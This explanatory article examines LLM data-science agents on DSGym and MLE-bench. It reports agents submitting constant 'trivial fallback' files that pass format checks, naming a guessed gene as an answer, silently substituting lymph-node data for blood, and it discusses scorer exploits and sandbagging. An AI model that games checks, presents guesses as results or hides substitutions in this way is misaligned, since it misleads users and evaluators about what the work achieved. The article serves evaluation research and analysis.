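# Simplicity bias in LLM agents: trivial fallback submissions in data-science tasks

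## What is a data-science agent asked to do, and what counts as a valid submission?

A data-science agent is a large language model that builds predictive models on its own. It writes code, reads the output, chooses the next step, and finally submits a file of predictions. Researchers usually test these agents on prediction contests that people have already entered, so they can compare the agents' scores with those on the human leaderboard.

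Some of the files contain no model predictions. When a software library is missing or a computation runs out of time, an agent may drop its approach and write the same number in every row, such as the median of the training data. The file still has the right rows and columns, so it passes the format check.

*DSGym* (Nie et al., 2026) uses the term "simplicity bias" for the tendency behind such runs, in which an agent that runs into technical difficulties abandons a complex strategy for a superficial one that is safe to submit. In neural network theory, the term has an older meaning, which is the tendency of training to find simple functions among the many that would fit the data. Here it refers to what a trained model does during a task.

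### A Kaggle-style task

Kaggle is a website where companies and research groups post prediction problems and competitors are ranked on a leaderboard. Google hosted a fairly typical contest there in 2017. Competitors received the daily page views of about 145,000 Wikipedia articles up to the start of September, and had to forecast the views for each day from 13 September to 13 November. That makes 62 forecasts per article, or almost nine million in total.

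Other contests have the same parts. The training data pair inputs with their correct answers, while the organisers keep the answers to the test inputs hidden. The organisers also fix a metric in advance, which is a formula that turns the distance between predictions and hidden answers into one score. They supply a sample submission to show the expected layout. In the Wikipedia contest, this file has a header with the columns "Id" and "Visits", then one row for each article and day. The competitor's own file, usually named submission.csv, must follow that layout.

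The numbers in a sample submission are placeholders. The sample rows in the Wikipedia contest's description forecast zero visits. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate hundreds of small artificial tasks whose sample files contain random predictions and serve only to show the format. If an agent renamed such a file and submitted it, the submission would have the correct layout.

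*Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of Packt's handbook for Kaggle competitors, explains that Kaggle divides the test set, whose answers are hidden, into two parts. The public part feeds the leaderboard that everyone sees during the contest, and the private part decides the final ranking. The split is usually random, or by date for forecasting tasks. In *MLE-bench*, OpenAI's benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) compare agents with the private leaderboard because they found that human entries sometimes overfit the public one.

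Kaggle often withholds the test answers even after a contest ends, so the code repository for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* contains scripts that split a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. Grading can then run offline, but the agent's scores are comparable with human scores only to the extent that the new test set resembles the original. Chan and colleagues checked the resemblance by confirming that the sample submission scores about the same on both. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing competitions that still accept entries, so Kaggle scores the agent's file against the original hidden answers.

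### The agent's loop

Zhou and colleagues write the agent's work as a sequence of actions and observations. Before step *t* the model has in front of it the history

*h*ₜ = (*I*, *T*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁),

where *I* is the task description, *T* the set of tools, each *a* an action (usually a piece of code) and each *o* the observation that came back. The model produces the next action *a*ₜ, the environment runs it and returns *o*ₜ, and both join the history. The loop ends when the agent submits or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. Only then does the grader compare the predictions with the hidden answers.

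In DSGym, each turn consists of reasoning, a block of Python and the output of that block. Variables stay in memory between turns, so the agent only needs to load the data once. Given a small table of house prices, the agent might start by printing the column names. It might then hold back a fifth of the training rows, fit a model on the rest, measure the error on the held-back rows, and try a second model. When it judges the result good enough, it writes submission.csv and ends the run with a short summary.

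The agent receives errors the same way it receives results. If its code imports a package that the environment lacks, the observation is an error message about a missing module, and the agent has to decide what to do without human help. It can look for another package that does the job, write the missing function itself, or settle for something simpler. The program that runs the model's code and passes back the output is called the scaffold. The full record of the run, including the reasoning, code, outputs, errors and final answer, is called the trajectory.

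### DSGym's environment and its competitions

DSGym runs each agent in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files and packages. The container includes common data-science libraries, and the agent can read the competition data but not change it. Nie and colleagues turned off web search and other external tools for their evaluations. According to Together AI's companion post, *DSGym* (2026), an agent working on the Kaggle tasks has 10 hours in total and 2 hours for any single code execution.

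These limits vary widely between benchmarks. Chan and colleagues allow 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one graphics processor. During training, which required thousands of quick runs, Zhou and colleagues allowed 20 turns and 90 seconds per execution, on datasets of at most 200 examples. Such limits affect whether an ambitious model was feasible in a given run, so a reader of the trajectory needs to know them before judging the agent's choice.

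Nie and colleagues assembled a set of prediction tasks called DSPredict. They began with 276 finished competitions that still accepted entries. They kept those with a CSV submission file, a working leaderboard, a clear description and a dataset small enough to handle, and dropped puzzles that require no real modelling. This left 92 competitions in two groups.

DSGym's 38 easy competitions are mostly from Kaggle's Playground Series, a set of practice contests on tidy tables. They also include two beginners' classics, predicting who survived the Titanic and what houses will sell for. The 54 hard competitions are far more varied, and include recognising individual humpback whales, predicting earthquakes from sensor signals, forecasting shop sales, and estimating the position and orientation of every car in a street photograph. The Titanic data take up about 100 kilobytes, while several of the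 hard datasets exceed 10 gigabytes. DSGym also includes the 22 least complex competitions from MLE-bench and a separate set of data-analysis questions that require a short answer instead of a prediction file.

### The four measures

Nie and colleagues grade a run on the prediction tasks in four ways.

A submission is valid if submission.csv exists and has exactly the number of items and the column headers the competition requires, regardless of accuracy. The valid-submission rate is the share of tasks on which the agent produces a valid submission.

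A run is above median if its score is better than the median score on the competition's leaderboard. For error metrics, lower scores are better.

The percentile gives the agent's place in the field: a percentile of 30 means that its score beat 30% of the other submissions.

The medal measure records whether the score would have earned at least a bronze medal. Nie and colleagues follow MLE-bench, which uses Kaggle's own medal thresholds. These depend on how many teams took part in the competition.

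| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

The extra 0.2% adds one gold medal for every 500 teams, so the top 14 teams earn gold in a contest with 2,000. The last bronze place is 24th in a contest with 60 teams, 100th with 500 teams (the top fifth), and 200th with 2,000 teams (the top tenth). Kaggle does not award medals in every competition, but Chan and colleagues apply the thresholds to all 75 of theirs. Even the most generous bronze threshold, the top 40%, is above the median, so every medal is also an above-median result, and every above-median result is also a valid submission.

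For the easy competitions, Nie and colleagues report the percentile instead of the medal rate, because the top scores on those leaderboards are so close that medals carry little information. Other work still reports the medal rate as a headline figure. *Praxist* (2026), which describes a newer agent system, applies the MLE-bench thresholds to the full set of 75 tasks and counts a task without a final score as no medal, so that missing results cannot inflate the average.

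Early agents often failed to produce a valid submission. When Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle contests, it produced a submission in 70.7% of attempts but a valid one in only 54.9%. The agents had a tool they could use as often as they liked to check whether a file was valid. It returns an error message if the file is invalid, but never gives a score. Human competitors on Kaggle can typically have up to five submissions a day scored on the public leaderboard, whereas an agent in MLE-bench can estimate the quality of its predictions only by holding back some training data and testing itself on that.

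MLE-bench also requires that a model separate from the agent produce the predictions, and the agent may not fill in the file from its own knowledge. The format check cannot enforce this rule. OpenAI describes the checking server as a test of the submission's structure, and a column of identical medians has the same structure as a tuned model's output.

### The best constant under each metric

A constant prediction is the same output for every test case, regardless of the input. The constant that scores best depends on the metric. Let *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ be the true answers and *c* the constant.

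Under absolute error, the total is Σ|*y*ᵢ − *c*|. Raising *c* by a tiny amount increases the error by that amount for every answer below *c* and reduces it by the same amount for every answer above. The total therefore falls as long as more answers lie above *c* than below, and it reaches its minimum at the median, where the two counts balance.

The total squared error is Σ(*y*ᵢ − *c*)². Its derivative with respect to *c*, −2Σ(*y*ᵢ − *c*), is zero when *c* equals the mean.

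Log loss applies when the agent must give a probability to each of several classes. It is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the agent gave to the correct class. Suppose class *k* makes up a share *f*ₖ of the rows and the agent gives it the same probability *p*ₖ on every row. The loss is then −Σ*f*ₖ log *p*ₖ. Minimising this while the probabilities sum to 1 requires the ratio *f*ₖ/*p*ₖ to be the same for every class. The shares also sum to 1, so that ratio is 1 and the best constant prediction is the class frequencies, *p*ₖ = *f*ₖ.

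AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the scores rank the cases. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. A constant prediction ties every pair, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 whatever the constant.

For example, suppose five articles had 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 visits. The median is 3, but the last article raises the mean to 10.

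| Constant prediction | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the median) | 8.2 | 275 |
| 10 (the mean) | 12 | 226 |

Among constant predictions, the median gives the lowest absolute error and the mean gives the lowest squared error. If the task is instead to predict whether an article had more than 3 visits, the best constant probability is 0.4, because two of the five articles did. Its log loss is 0.673 (in natural logarithms). Predicting 0.5 on every row is slightly worse, at 0.693. Predicting 0 on every row is much worse, because the loss on the two positive cases is infinite unless the grader caps it. AUC compares each of the two positives with each of the three negatives. A constant prediction ties all six pairs, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 3/6, or 0.5.

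An agent does not have the test answers, so it must compute the constant from the training data. The result is close to the best constant if the training and test cases come from the same source, but less close in a forecasting contest where the general level of the target has shifted since the training period. The calculation takes a line or two of code, needs no special library, and finishes quickly even on a large table.

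## What does a trivial fallback look like, and how does it differ from a sensible simple model?

Nie and colleagues published condensed records of two DSGym runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to medium reasoning effort, filled its submission file with medians. The file for a contest about cars in street photographs beat fewer than 5% of the leaderboard entries, while the file for the Wikipedia page-view contest beat just over half. Both files were valid and came from very simple calculations, so simplicity alone does not make a submission a trivial fallback, and the steps that led to each file are more informative.

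### Eleven identical cars

The car contest, pku-autonomous-driving, supplies photographs taken from a car in traffic. Competitors predict each vehicle's pose, which consists of three numbers for its position relative to the camera and three for its rotation, and attach a confidence to each prediction.

*JASMUR*, Park and Darbaz's Stanford course project on the same data, explains the score. A predicted car counts as a hit only if its position and rotation are both close enough to a real car's. The scorer applies this test at ten levels of strictness, with the rotation tolerance shrinking from 50 degrees to 5, and averages the resulting precision.

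The agent began with the training labels, which cover 4,262 images. It computed the median of each pose component (44.89 metres for distance from the camera) and the median number of cars per image (11).

Next, the agent tried to estimate how many cars each image contains. The dataset includes masks, which are black-and-white images that mark out parts of a photograph. The agent planned to count the separate white patches with cv2, the Python version of the OpenCV image library, but the import failed because the environment did not have cv2.

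The agent then tried two substitutes, the total white area of each mask and the number of distinct non-zero pixel values in it. Their correlations with the true number of cars were practically zero (−0.0056 and 0.0336, respectively).

The agent then gave up on using the images and predicted 11 cars for each of the 2,021 test photographs, all at the median pose and with confidence 1.0. The file was valid and reached percentile 4.57. The entrant gebbissimo reports a field of 864, so the agent beat roughly 40 entries.

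A file like this could hardly score well. *ApolloCar3D* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes what appears to be the same set of photographs, with an average of 11.7 cars per image, spread widely over the scene. Most of the cars are driving either towards the camera car or away from it. One fixed pose can be close to very few of them. Taking the median of each component separately may even produce a pose that no real car has. If half the cars face one way and half the other, the median heading can fall somewhere in between.

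The copies make the result worse. Average precision usually lets each real car match only one prediction, so at least ten of the eleven identical predictions in every image are false positives. Predicting the correct number of cars would have changed little, because the agent would still have placed them all in the same spot.

There may also be a bug. The condensed code that Nie and colleagues print uses the median yaw for both yaw and vertical position. If the full code did the same, it also put every predicted car at the wrong height.

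### What the failed checks showed

The two correlations show only that two crude features of the masks have no linear relationship with the number of cars. White area depends heavily on distance, since one nearby car can cover more pixels than ten distant ones. The count of distinct pixel values was even less likely to work, because a strictly black-and-white mask has one non-zero value however many cars it shows. Any variation the agent measured probably came from image compression.

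It is also unclear which cars the masks mark. Nie and colleagues describe the task as estimating the pose of all "unmasked" vehicles, which suggests the masks cover cars excluded from scoring. Park and Darbaz write that the masks help a model focus on relevant regions. If the masks cover excluded cars, the agent's original plan would have failed even with cv2 installed, because it would have counted the wrong cars.

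In the printed record, the agent never opens a photograph, so its checks gave no evidence about whether a model could use the photographs to predict the number of cars, let alone their positions and headings.

### What else the agent could have done

The missing function, which finds connected components (groups of white pixels that touch one another), was easy to replace. SciPy and scikit-image both have equivalents, `scipy.ndimage.label` and `skimage.measure.label`. An agent with neither library can write the function in a few lines of Python. The code starts at any white pixel, spreads to touching white pixels until none are left, counts them as one group, and repeats from the next unvisited white pixel.

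Nie and colleagues do not list the packages in the container, but they recommend SciPy in their instructions for DSGym's data-analysis questions, so it was probably available here too. The agent read the masks after the cv2 import had failed, so it must have had another way to open image files, which would presumably have worked for the photographs as well.

A competitive entry needed much more than a patch counter. Gebbissimo trained a neural network that finds the centre of each car in the image and estimates the six pose numbers from there, then used simple geometry to improve the estimates. Most cars stand on a nearly flat plane, so a car's height relative to the camera is almost a linear function of its other two coordinates. This entry came 145th. RayXie29 (2020), in *Peking University/Baidu*, combined four networks of the same type, monitored training with the contest's own metric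 on a held-out fifth of the images, and came 32nd. Park and Darbaz used a ready-made detector to find each car, cropped the image around it, and estimated the pose from the crop.

The agent may not have been able to follow any of them. Ready-made detectors need downloaded weights, and the agent had no web access during the evaluation. Training a network from scratch on about 4,000 large photographs might have taken longer than the two hours allowed for each execution, especially without a graphics processor. The agent did not try, so the printed record does not show whether it could have succeeded.

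Simpler improvements were possible. The agent could have grouped the training poses into 11 clusters and predicted one car at the centre of each. The prediction would still be the same for every image, but the cars would be in different, plausible places. The agent could also have held back some labelled images and scored its predictions on them, which needs no image library. A score close to zero would have shown that the file was nearly worthless.

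### The 30-day median

In the Wikipedia contest, the agent loaded 145,063 series of daily page views covering 803 dates and replaced missing values with zero. It then set aside 62 days, the length of the real forecasting period, and compared several simple forecasts on them.

The contest metric is SMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error. For a day with *A* actual views and a forecast of *F*, the error is

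2|*F* − *A*| / (|*F*| + |*A*|),

or zero if both numbers are zero. The score is the average over all articles and days. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2, and lower is better.

| Forecast | SMAPE on the held-out window |
|---|---|
| Last observed value | 0.462 |
| Mean of the last 30 days | 0.461 |
| Weekly seasonal pattern | 0.416 |
| Median of the last 30 days | 0.404 |

The agent chose the 30-day median, matched each article's median to the contest's 8,993,906 forecast IDs, and rounded the medians to whole views. The submission reached the 51.33rd percentile.

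The median suits SMAPE, which penalizes forecasts equally for being too high or too low by the same ratio. Forecasting double the true value gives an error of 0.67, as does forecasting half of it. Page views have occasional spikes, which pull up the mean, as in the earlier example of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 visits. Forecasting the median, 3, gives an average SMAPE of 0.68, while forecasting the mean, 10, gives 1.22.

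Rounding helps too. On a day with no views, a forecast of 0.3 gets the maximum error of 2, and rounding it to 0 removes the error entirely. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, found that about 26% of the Wikipedia series drop to zero at least some of the time.

Nie and colleagues go further and write that the median outperforms "more 'sophisticated' but less stable deep learning models". The run does not support this, since the agent never trained such a model. The contest results are evidence against the claim, as Bojer and Meldgaard report that neural networks won and took six of the top eight places.

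Their benchmark also gives a rough idea of how much more accurate the agent's forecast could have been. They divided the error of each leading entry by the error of the naïve forecast, which repeats the last observed value, and got 0.73 for the winner and 0.82 for the 50th-placed entry. On the agent's own held-out window, the median's error was 0.404 and the last-value forecast's was 0.462, a ratio of about 0.87. The windows differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with a result in the middle of the field.

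The eighth-placed entrant did use medians for the noisier articles, taking medians over several windows and then the median of those. For articles with a clear signal, the entrant used a Kalman filter, which updates its estimate of a series as each new observation arrives. The entry's score was only about 6% worse than the winner's. A test the agent ran had shown that the weekly pattern is informative, so the agent could have moved in this direction with little extra work, for instance by computing a separate median for each weekday.

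### Criteria for a trivial fallback

| | Car-pose run | Web-traffic run |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent score its method on held-out data? | No | Yes, on 62 days |
| Do the predictions depend on the test inputs? | No, every image gets the same cars | Yes, each article gets its own median |
| Which alternatives did it try? | Two ways of counting cars, none of estimating a pose | Three other forecasts of the target itself |
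| Did it tell the user how simple the method was? | Unknown | Unknown |

The answers to the last question are unknown because the condensed records omit the agents' closing summaries, which DSGym's instructions require. If an agent wrote "I could not use the images, so every prediction is the same", the car-pose score would not improve, but the user would know to discard the file. The agent would mislead the user if it described the file as the output of a pose-estimation model.

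By the other three criteria, the car-pose submission is a trivial fallback. The agent abandoned its approach, submitted a constant, and had no evidence that a better solution was infeasible. The web-traffic submission is a sensible baseline from an agent that stopped early. Nie and colleagues praise its validation but still list it among their low-effort cases.

Many careful data scientists write a constant submission in the first few minutes, to test the file format and to have something to submit if later work fails. It becomes a trivial fallback only if the agent makes it the final answer without having looked properly for something better.

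Not every fallback is trivial. Bojer and Meldgaard needed one for their benchmark because some contests asked for forecasts of series with no history. In those cases they used the mean at the next level up in the data, such as a whole group of products, and went up another level if that level had no data either. They used the fallback only where the normal method could not run, and documented it for each dataset.

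### Testing the criteria on forecasting contests

Forecasting is a good test because its researchers have spent decades testing simple methods against complex ones in contests. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, recounts the M competitions organised by Spyros Makridakis. In the first contest and the third, M3, simple methods were at least as accurate as more complex ones, including neural networks. The M3 winner combined a straight-line trend with exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent observations more weight.

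The fourth contest, M4, covered 100,000 series and had more mixed results. Bojer and Meldgaard note that the top two entries used machine learning adapted to forecasting, while standard machine-learning models did poorly. Simple entries still did well. The median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of methods for averaging forecasts.

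The reason is partly statistical. A more flexible model can capture more of the pattern, but it has to estimate more quantities from the same data, and each estimate adds error. Suppose a series follows a straight line with slope *b* per day, plus independent daily noise with standard deviation *σ*. A forecaster has *n* days of history and wants to predict a day that lies *d* days after the midpoint of that history. Leaving aside the noise on the predicted day itself, which no method can remove, the expected squared errors are

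flat forecast (the mean of the history): *σ*²/*n* + *b*²*d*²

fitted trend line: *σ*²/*n* + *σ*²*d*²/*S*, where *S* = *n*(*n*² − 1)/12.

The flat forecast is wrong by *bd* because it ignores the trend. The trend line avoids this bias, but its slope is estimated, and the resulting uncertainty in the forecast grows with distance. The trend line is better only if the absolute value of *b* is larger than *σ*/√*S*.

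With 30 days of history, *S* is 2,247.5 and the threshold is about 2.1% of *σ* per day. Over a 62-day forecasting period, a slope of that size adds up to 1.3*σ*. If the true trend is weaker than that, the flat forecast is more accurate on average, even though the trend line is the correct model. More history lowers the threshold quickly, because *S* grows with the cube of *n*. Pooling thousands of related series can help for a similar reason. The winners of all six Kaggle contests that Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed used models that learned across series.

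If each day's value equals the previous day's plus an unpredictable step, there is nothing more to learn, and the last observed value is the best available forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a guide to common mistakes in testing forecasts, warns that any apparent advantage of a complex method on such a series is due to chance, and that comparison with a simple benchmark is therefore essential.

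In other contests a simple method leaves a great deal on the table. Bojer and Meldgaard compared the winners of their six contests with the better of two simple benchmarks, the last observed value and the value from the same point in the previous season. The winners' errors were between 27% and 74% lower. The contests also differed in how well a slightly more careful simple method did:

- In a 2014 contest on Walmart's weekly sales, the third-placed entrant lined up the holidays and averaged the two closest weeks from the year before, adjusted for growth and warm days. The result was 4% worse than the winner's.
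- In a 2015 contest on daily sales at Rossmann, a chain of shops, a median by shop, weekday, year and promotion looked just as reasonable. The winner beat it by 31%.

Someone could have told these two cases apart by scoring the methods on held-out data, but not from the code alone. The candidates would have had to include a strong method as well as weak ones.

This is the weak point of the web-traffic run. The agent's test showed that the median was the best of four simple forecasts. It could not show whether a trained model would do better, because a held-out comparison only ranks the methods it includes, and the agent did not include one. To support a strong claim that the simple forecast was good enough, the agent would have had to try at least one method with a good record on similar data, or show that the time limit ruled this out.

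Whether predictions depend on the test inputs is a less reliable sign of a trivial fallback. If the inputs carry no information about the target, the best constant is the correct answer, and predictions that vary from row to row only add noise. A constant submission is therefore a reason to read the trajectory, and whether it counts as a fallback depends on what the agent found out before choosing it. In the car contest, a constant was not justified, because each photograph plainly shows where the cars are and hundreds of entrants had extracted better predictions from the same images.

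### A guess in place of a calculation

A similar retreat can happen when the task asks for a single answer. One of DSGym's biology questions concerns a table of gene activity in 51,367 cells. It asks which of the 2,000 most variable genes has the strongest donor-specific pattern, meaning that its activity differs between the people who donated the cells. The question defines the score exactly:

variance between donors / (variance within donors + cell-type effect + 0.01).

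GPT-5.1 tried to fit a separate linear regression for each of the 2,000 genes. This required converting the data from a compact format that stores only non-zero values into a full table, and the computation ran out of time. The agent noted that it could not finish the scoring and answered with the first gene on its list, which was wrong. If the list's order was unrelated to the score, the guess had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right.

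The regression was unnecessary. The reference solution calculates the three quantities in the formula directly from group averages and variances, and it finished within the limit. The agent's regression also had no unique solution, because it gave every donor group and every cell type its own column of zeros and ones. In each row the donor columns add up to 1, and so do the cell-type columns, which makes one column redundant. More time might therefore not have helped. A random sample of 5,000 cells would have cut the computation roughly tenfold and exposed this fault early.

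The same criteria apply here with small changes. The agent did not test its answer, the answer did not depend on any computed score, and the agent tried no second method after the timeout. Disclosure is more complicated because the agent admitted the problem in its working, but DSGym's instructions ask for a final answer that addresses the question directly and contains no other text. A reader who saw only that answer would not know that the gene name was a guess. Under the same instructions, the agent should answer only when it has enough evidence, so it should not have named a gene.

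A guess of this kind, such as picking the first gene on a list, is also harder to defend than a constant in a prediction file because it doesn't estimate anything. A constant such as the training median is at least an estimate, and its error is often moderate.

### Fabrication, scorer exploits and deliberate underperformance

**Fabrication** means ending a run by asserting a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The first-gene answer is both a fabrication and the question-answering equivalent of a trivial fallback, because the agent gave up on the calculation and then named a gene as if it had finished. The car-pose file is harder to classify. Its identical rows are poor estimates, but we can't tell whether the agent also made a false statement without the missing summary, though the confidence of 1.0 on every car is a bad sign.

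An agent can also fabricate a result after doing a good deal of real work. In another DSGym run, Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had to compare gene activity in blood and lung. The data contained no cells labelled as blood, so the agent used lymph-node cells without mentioning the swap and reported a distance of 0.1761. The human experts also needed a substitute, but they chose spleen, a common stand-in for blood, and got 0.0668. The agent's answer was not a trivial fallback, because it carried out the full calculation, but it presented a result about lymph nodes as a result about blood.

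Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of three models working with files, tables and databases, and found the same behavior. When something the task named was missing, models sometimes substituted a plausible alternative. Roig calls this over-helpfulness and lists it as one of four recurring types of failure.

**Exploiting a flaw in the scorer** means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. For example, if a grader skipped every row with a blank prediction, an agent could submit only its easiest rows and appear very accurate. The car-pose agent did not exploit a flaw, because its uninformative file received the low score that the metric is meant to give such files.

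A trivial fallback can score as well as a sensible simple model when the evaluation is weak. If an evaluator checks only whether a submission is valid, a constant prediction earns full marks, and an agent that has learned this can get them without modelling anything. An agent can similarly exploit a metric on which a constant happens to score well.

An agent can also score highly without analysing the data even when it does not intend to exploit anything. Nie and colleagues gave models a question about an acupuncture trial and withheld the data, to see whether the question required it. One agent searched for the file, found nothing, and recognised the trial as a textbook example. It then typed the patient counts into its code from memory and calculated the percentages correctly. The benchmark was flawed because the question could be answered without the data. DSGym now filters out questions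 that most models can answer this way.

**Deliberate underperformance**, often called sandbagging, means that an agent knows it could do better but aims for a low score, perhaps to appear less capable. The resulting file can be identical to a trivial fallback, but an agent that falls back isn't trying to score low. It may simply have run out of ideas or decided that further work wasn't worth the effort.

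In the car-pose run, the agent tried two other ways of counting cars after its tool failed. This looks more like a poor search for a solution than an attempt to fail, although an agent hiding its ability could make the same attempts. Nie and colleagues suggest another motive, a preference for short trajectories and a safe, valid file. A single run cannot show which explanation is right. An evaluator would have to repeat the task many times, changing only the consequences the agent is told a high or low score will have, and check whether it submits the constant more often when a low score would serve it better.

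## Why does the valid-submission rate hide trivial fallbacks, and which scores expose them?

For the valid-submission rate, Nie and colleagues check only a file's format, so GPT-5.1's car-pose file counts as much as a winning entry would. When the cv2 import failed, the agent wrote a constant and the run counted as a success, but it would have counted as a failure if the agent had stopped and reported that it could not use the images.

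### Real models and fallbacks in one rate

Let *g* be the share of runs that submit a real model and *f* the share that submit a trivial fallback. A sensible simple model, such as the 30-day median in the web-traffic contest, belongs in *g*. Every valid file then falls into one group or the other, and the valid-submission rate is

*V* = *g* + *f*.

The remaining runs, a share of 1 − *V*, produce no valid file because the agent crashed, wrote a malformed file or reported that it could not do the task.

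Suppose a hypothetical agent A submits a real model on 60% of tasks and reports failure on the rest, so *g* = 60%, *f* = 0 and *V* = 60%. Agent B, also hypothetical, submits a real model on 45% of tasks and a fallback on another 40%, so *g* = 45%, *f* = 40% and *V* = 85%. B's valid-submission rate is 25 points higher, although A submits a real model more often.

The rate is just as misleading when developers use it to track one agent over time. If B's developers taught it to admit failure instead of submitting a constant, its rate would drop from 85% to 45%, though its modelling would be no worse. A's developers could raise its rate to 100% by adding one line to the scaffold that copies the sample submission into place before the agent starts, but *g* would still be 60%.

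Other measures rank the two agents differently. Suppose real models reach the 50th percentile on average, beat the median half the time, and average 60 on the normalised score described below. Suppose fallbacks reach the 5th percentile, never beat the median, and have a normalised score of 0. Runs without a valid file get zero on every measure.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-submission rate | 60% | 85% |
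| Above-median rate | 30% | 22.5% |
| Mean percentile | 30 | 24.5 |
| Mean normalised score | 36 | 27 |

### Above-median and medal rates

A fallback rarely beats the median human entry, so it usually adds nothing to the above-median rate or the medal rate. However, a real model that finishes below the threshold for either rate adds nothing to that rate either. An agent could improve from the 10th percentile to the 45th on every task without changing either rate.

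For the same reason, the gap between the valid-submission rate and the above-median rate does not measure *f*. Nie and colleagues attribute this gap to low-effort heuristics, but in the invented example, A has a gap of 30 points with no fallbacks, and B has a gap of 62.5 points with a fallback share of 40%. The gap is an upper limit on *f* only if no fallback beats the median.

Medals are a still coarser measure, as Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *MLE-World* when they compared versions of the AIDE scaffold. They trained a small language model to predict what a machine-learning program would print, without running it, and used the predictions to guide AIDE's search. They ran plain AIDE and five guided versions three times on each of 17 MLE-bench competitions, or 51 runs per version.

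In one set of eight-hour runs, the 306 final submissions won 31 gold medals. Seventeen of those came from a single contest on detecting insults in online comments, which had only 50 teams, so fifth place was enough for gold. Twelve of the 17 contests yielded no gold, and nine yielded no medal. In a contest on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams shared a perfect AUC of 1.0, so a submission that scored 0.99996 won no medal.

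The medal rate doesn't show differences between versions on such tasks. In a contest on identifying birds from recordings, no version won a medal, but the versions' mean percentiles ranged from 0 to 36.6.

Gold medals and percentiles can even rank agents in opposite orders. One of the guided versions, Fusion, writes a new program by combining four candidates and their predicted outputs. Its results in the eight-hour runs compare with plain AIDE's as follows:

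| Measure | Plain AIDE | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medals | 6 of 51 runs (11.8%) | 3 of 51 runs (5.9%) |
| Any medal | 11 of 51 runs | 11 of 51 runs |
| Valid-submission rate | 78.4% | 96.1% |
| Mean percentile, missing files as zero | 36.9 | 47.2 |
| Mean percentile of valid files only | 47.0 | 49.1 |

Plain AIDE's gold rate is twice Fusion's, but the difference is only three medals. Fusion leads by about 10 percentile points overall, mostly because it submitted more valid files. If Fusion had kept its average of 49.1 on valid files but had plain AIDE's valid-submission rate, its overall mean would have been about 38.5.

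Most of those extra files probably contained real models. Fusion's 46 valid files without a gold medal reached the 45.8th percentile on average, which would be surprisingly high for constant predictions. In later 12-hour runs, Fusion produced a valid file every time, but its lead in mean percentile shrank to 2.1 points (standard error 3.1).

### Percentile

Ko and colleagues use percentile as their main measure because it records progress below the median. But it also gives a fallback credit for every human entry the fallback beats, which is how the car-pose file earned 4.57 points. A constant submission gets a higher percentile in a contest with many abandoned or placeholder entries.

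This credit can change a ranking. In the invented example, B's real models contribute 22.5 points to its mean percentile, and its fallbacks contribute 0.4 times their average percentile. B overtakes A's mean of 30 once its fallbacks average above 18.75. In the web-traffic contest, the 30-day median reached the 51st percentile, and an agent would have received the same credit for submitting those medians without testing anything.

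Percentile is also an uneven scale. Where many entrants have similar scores, a small gain moves an agent past a large share of them. In a contest on converting written English into its spoken form, Ko and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.964 ranked at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th.

### The gold-normalised score

To give an uninformative file no credit, an evaluator can measure each score from the do-nothing score, the score that such a file gets on the task. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, use this approach to compare ways of managing an agent's memory over 100 attempts at the same task. Their gold-normalised score is

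100 × (*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*_gold − *s*₀),

where *s* is the agent's score, *s*₀ the do-nothing score and *s*_gold the score needed for a gold medal. A do-nothing submission gets 0 and a submission at the gold threshold gets 100. The formula also works for error metrics, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

Suppose a contest uses AUC, so *s*₀ = 0.5, and gold requires 0.95. An agent that reaches 0.80 has covered 0.30 of the 0.45 between *s*₀ and gold, so it scores 66.7. A constant prediction has an AUC of 0.5, so it scores 0.

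Tam and colleagues set *s*₀ by definition for AUC and Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between predictions and answers is to a straight line. For the other metrics, they score a do-nothing file with the competition's grader.

| Metric | Do-nothing submission | Example contest | *s*₀ | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | Random ranking | Detecting whale calls | 0.5 | 0.990 |
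| Pearson correlation (higher is better) | Uninformative prediction | Matching patent phrases | 0 | 0.870 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | Class frequencies | Telling icebergs from ships | 0.693 | 0.114 |
| Root mean squared error (lower is better) | Mean pixel value | Cleaning scanned documents | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| Jaccard overlap (higher is better) | The whole tweet, unchanged | Finding the words that carry a tweet's sentiment | 0.593 | 0.727 |

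The tweet contest shows why the raw score is a poor guide. An agent that returns every tweet unchanged gets a respectable-looking overlap of 0.593 with the correct answers. On the normalised scale, that agent scores 0, and an agent with an overlap of 0.66 scores 50.

For log loss and squared error, these do-nothing submissions are the best constants described earlier. A constant that an agent estimates from the training data should score zero or slightly below.

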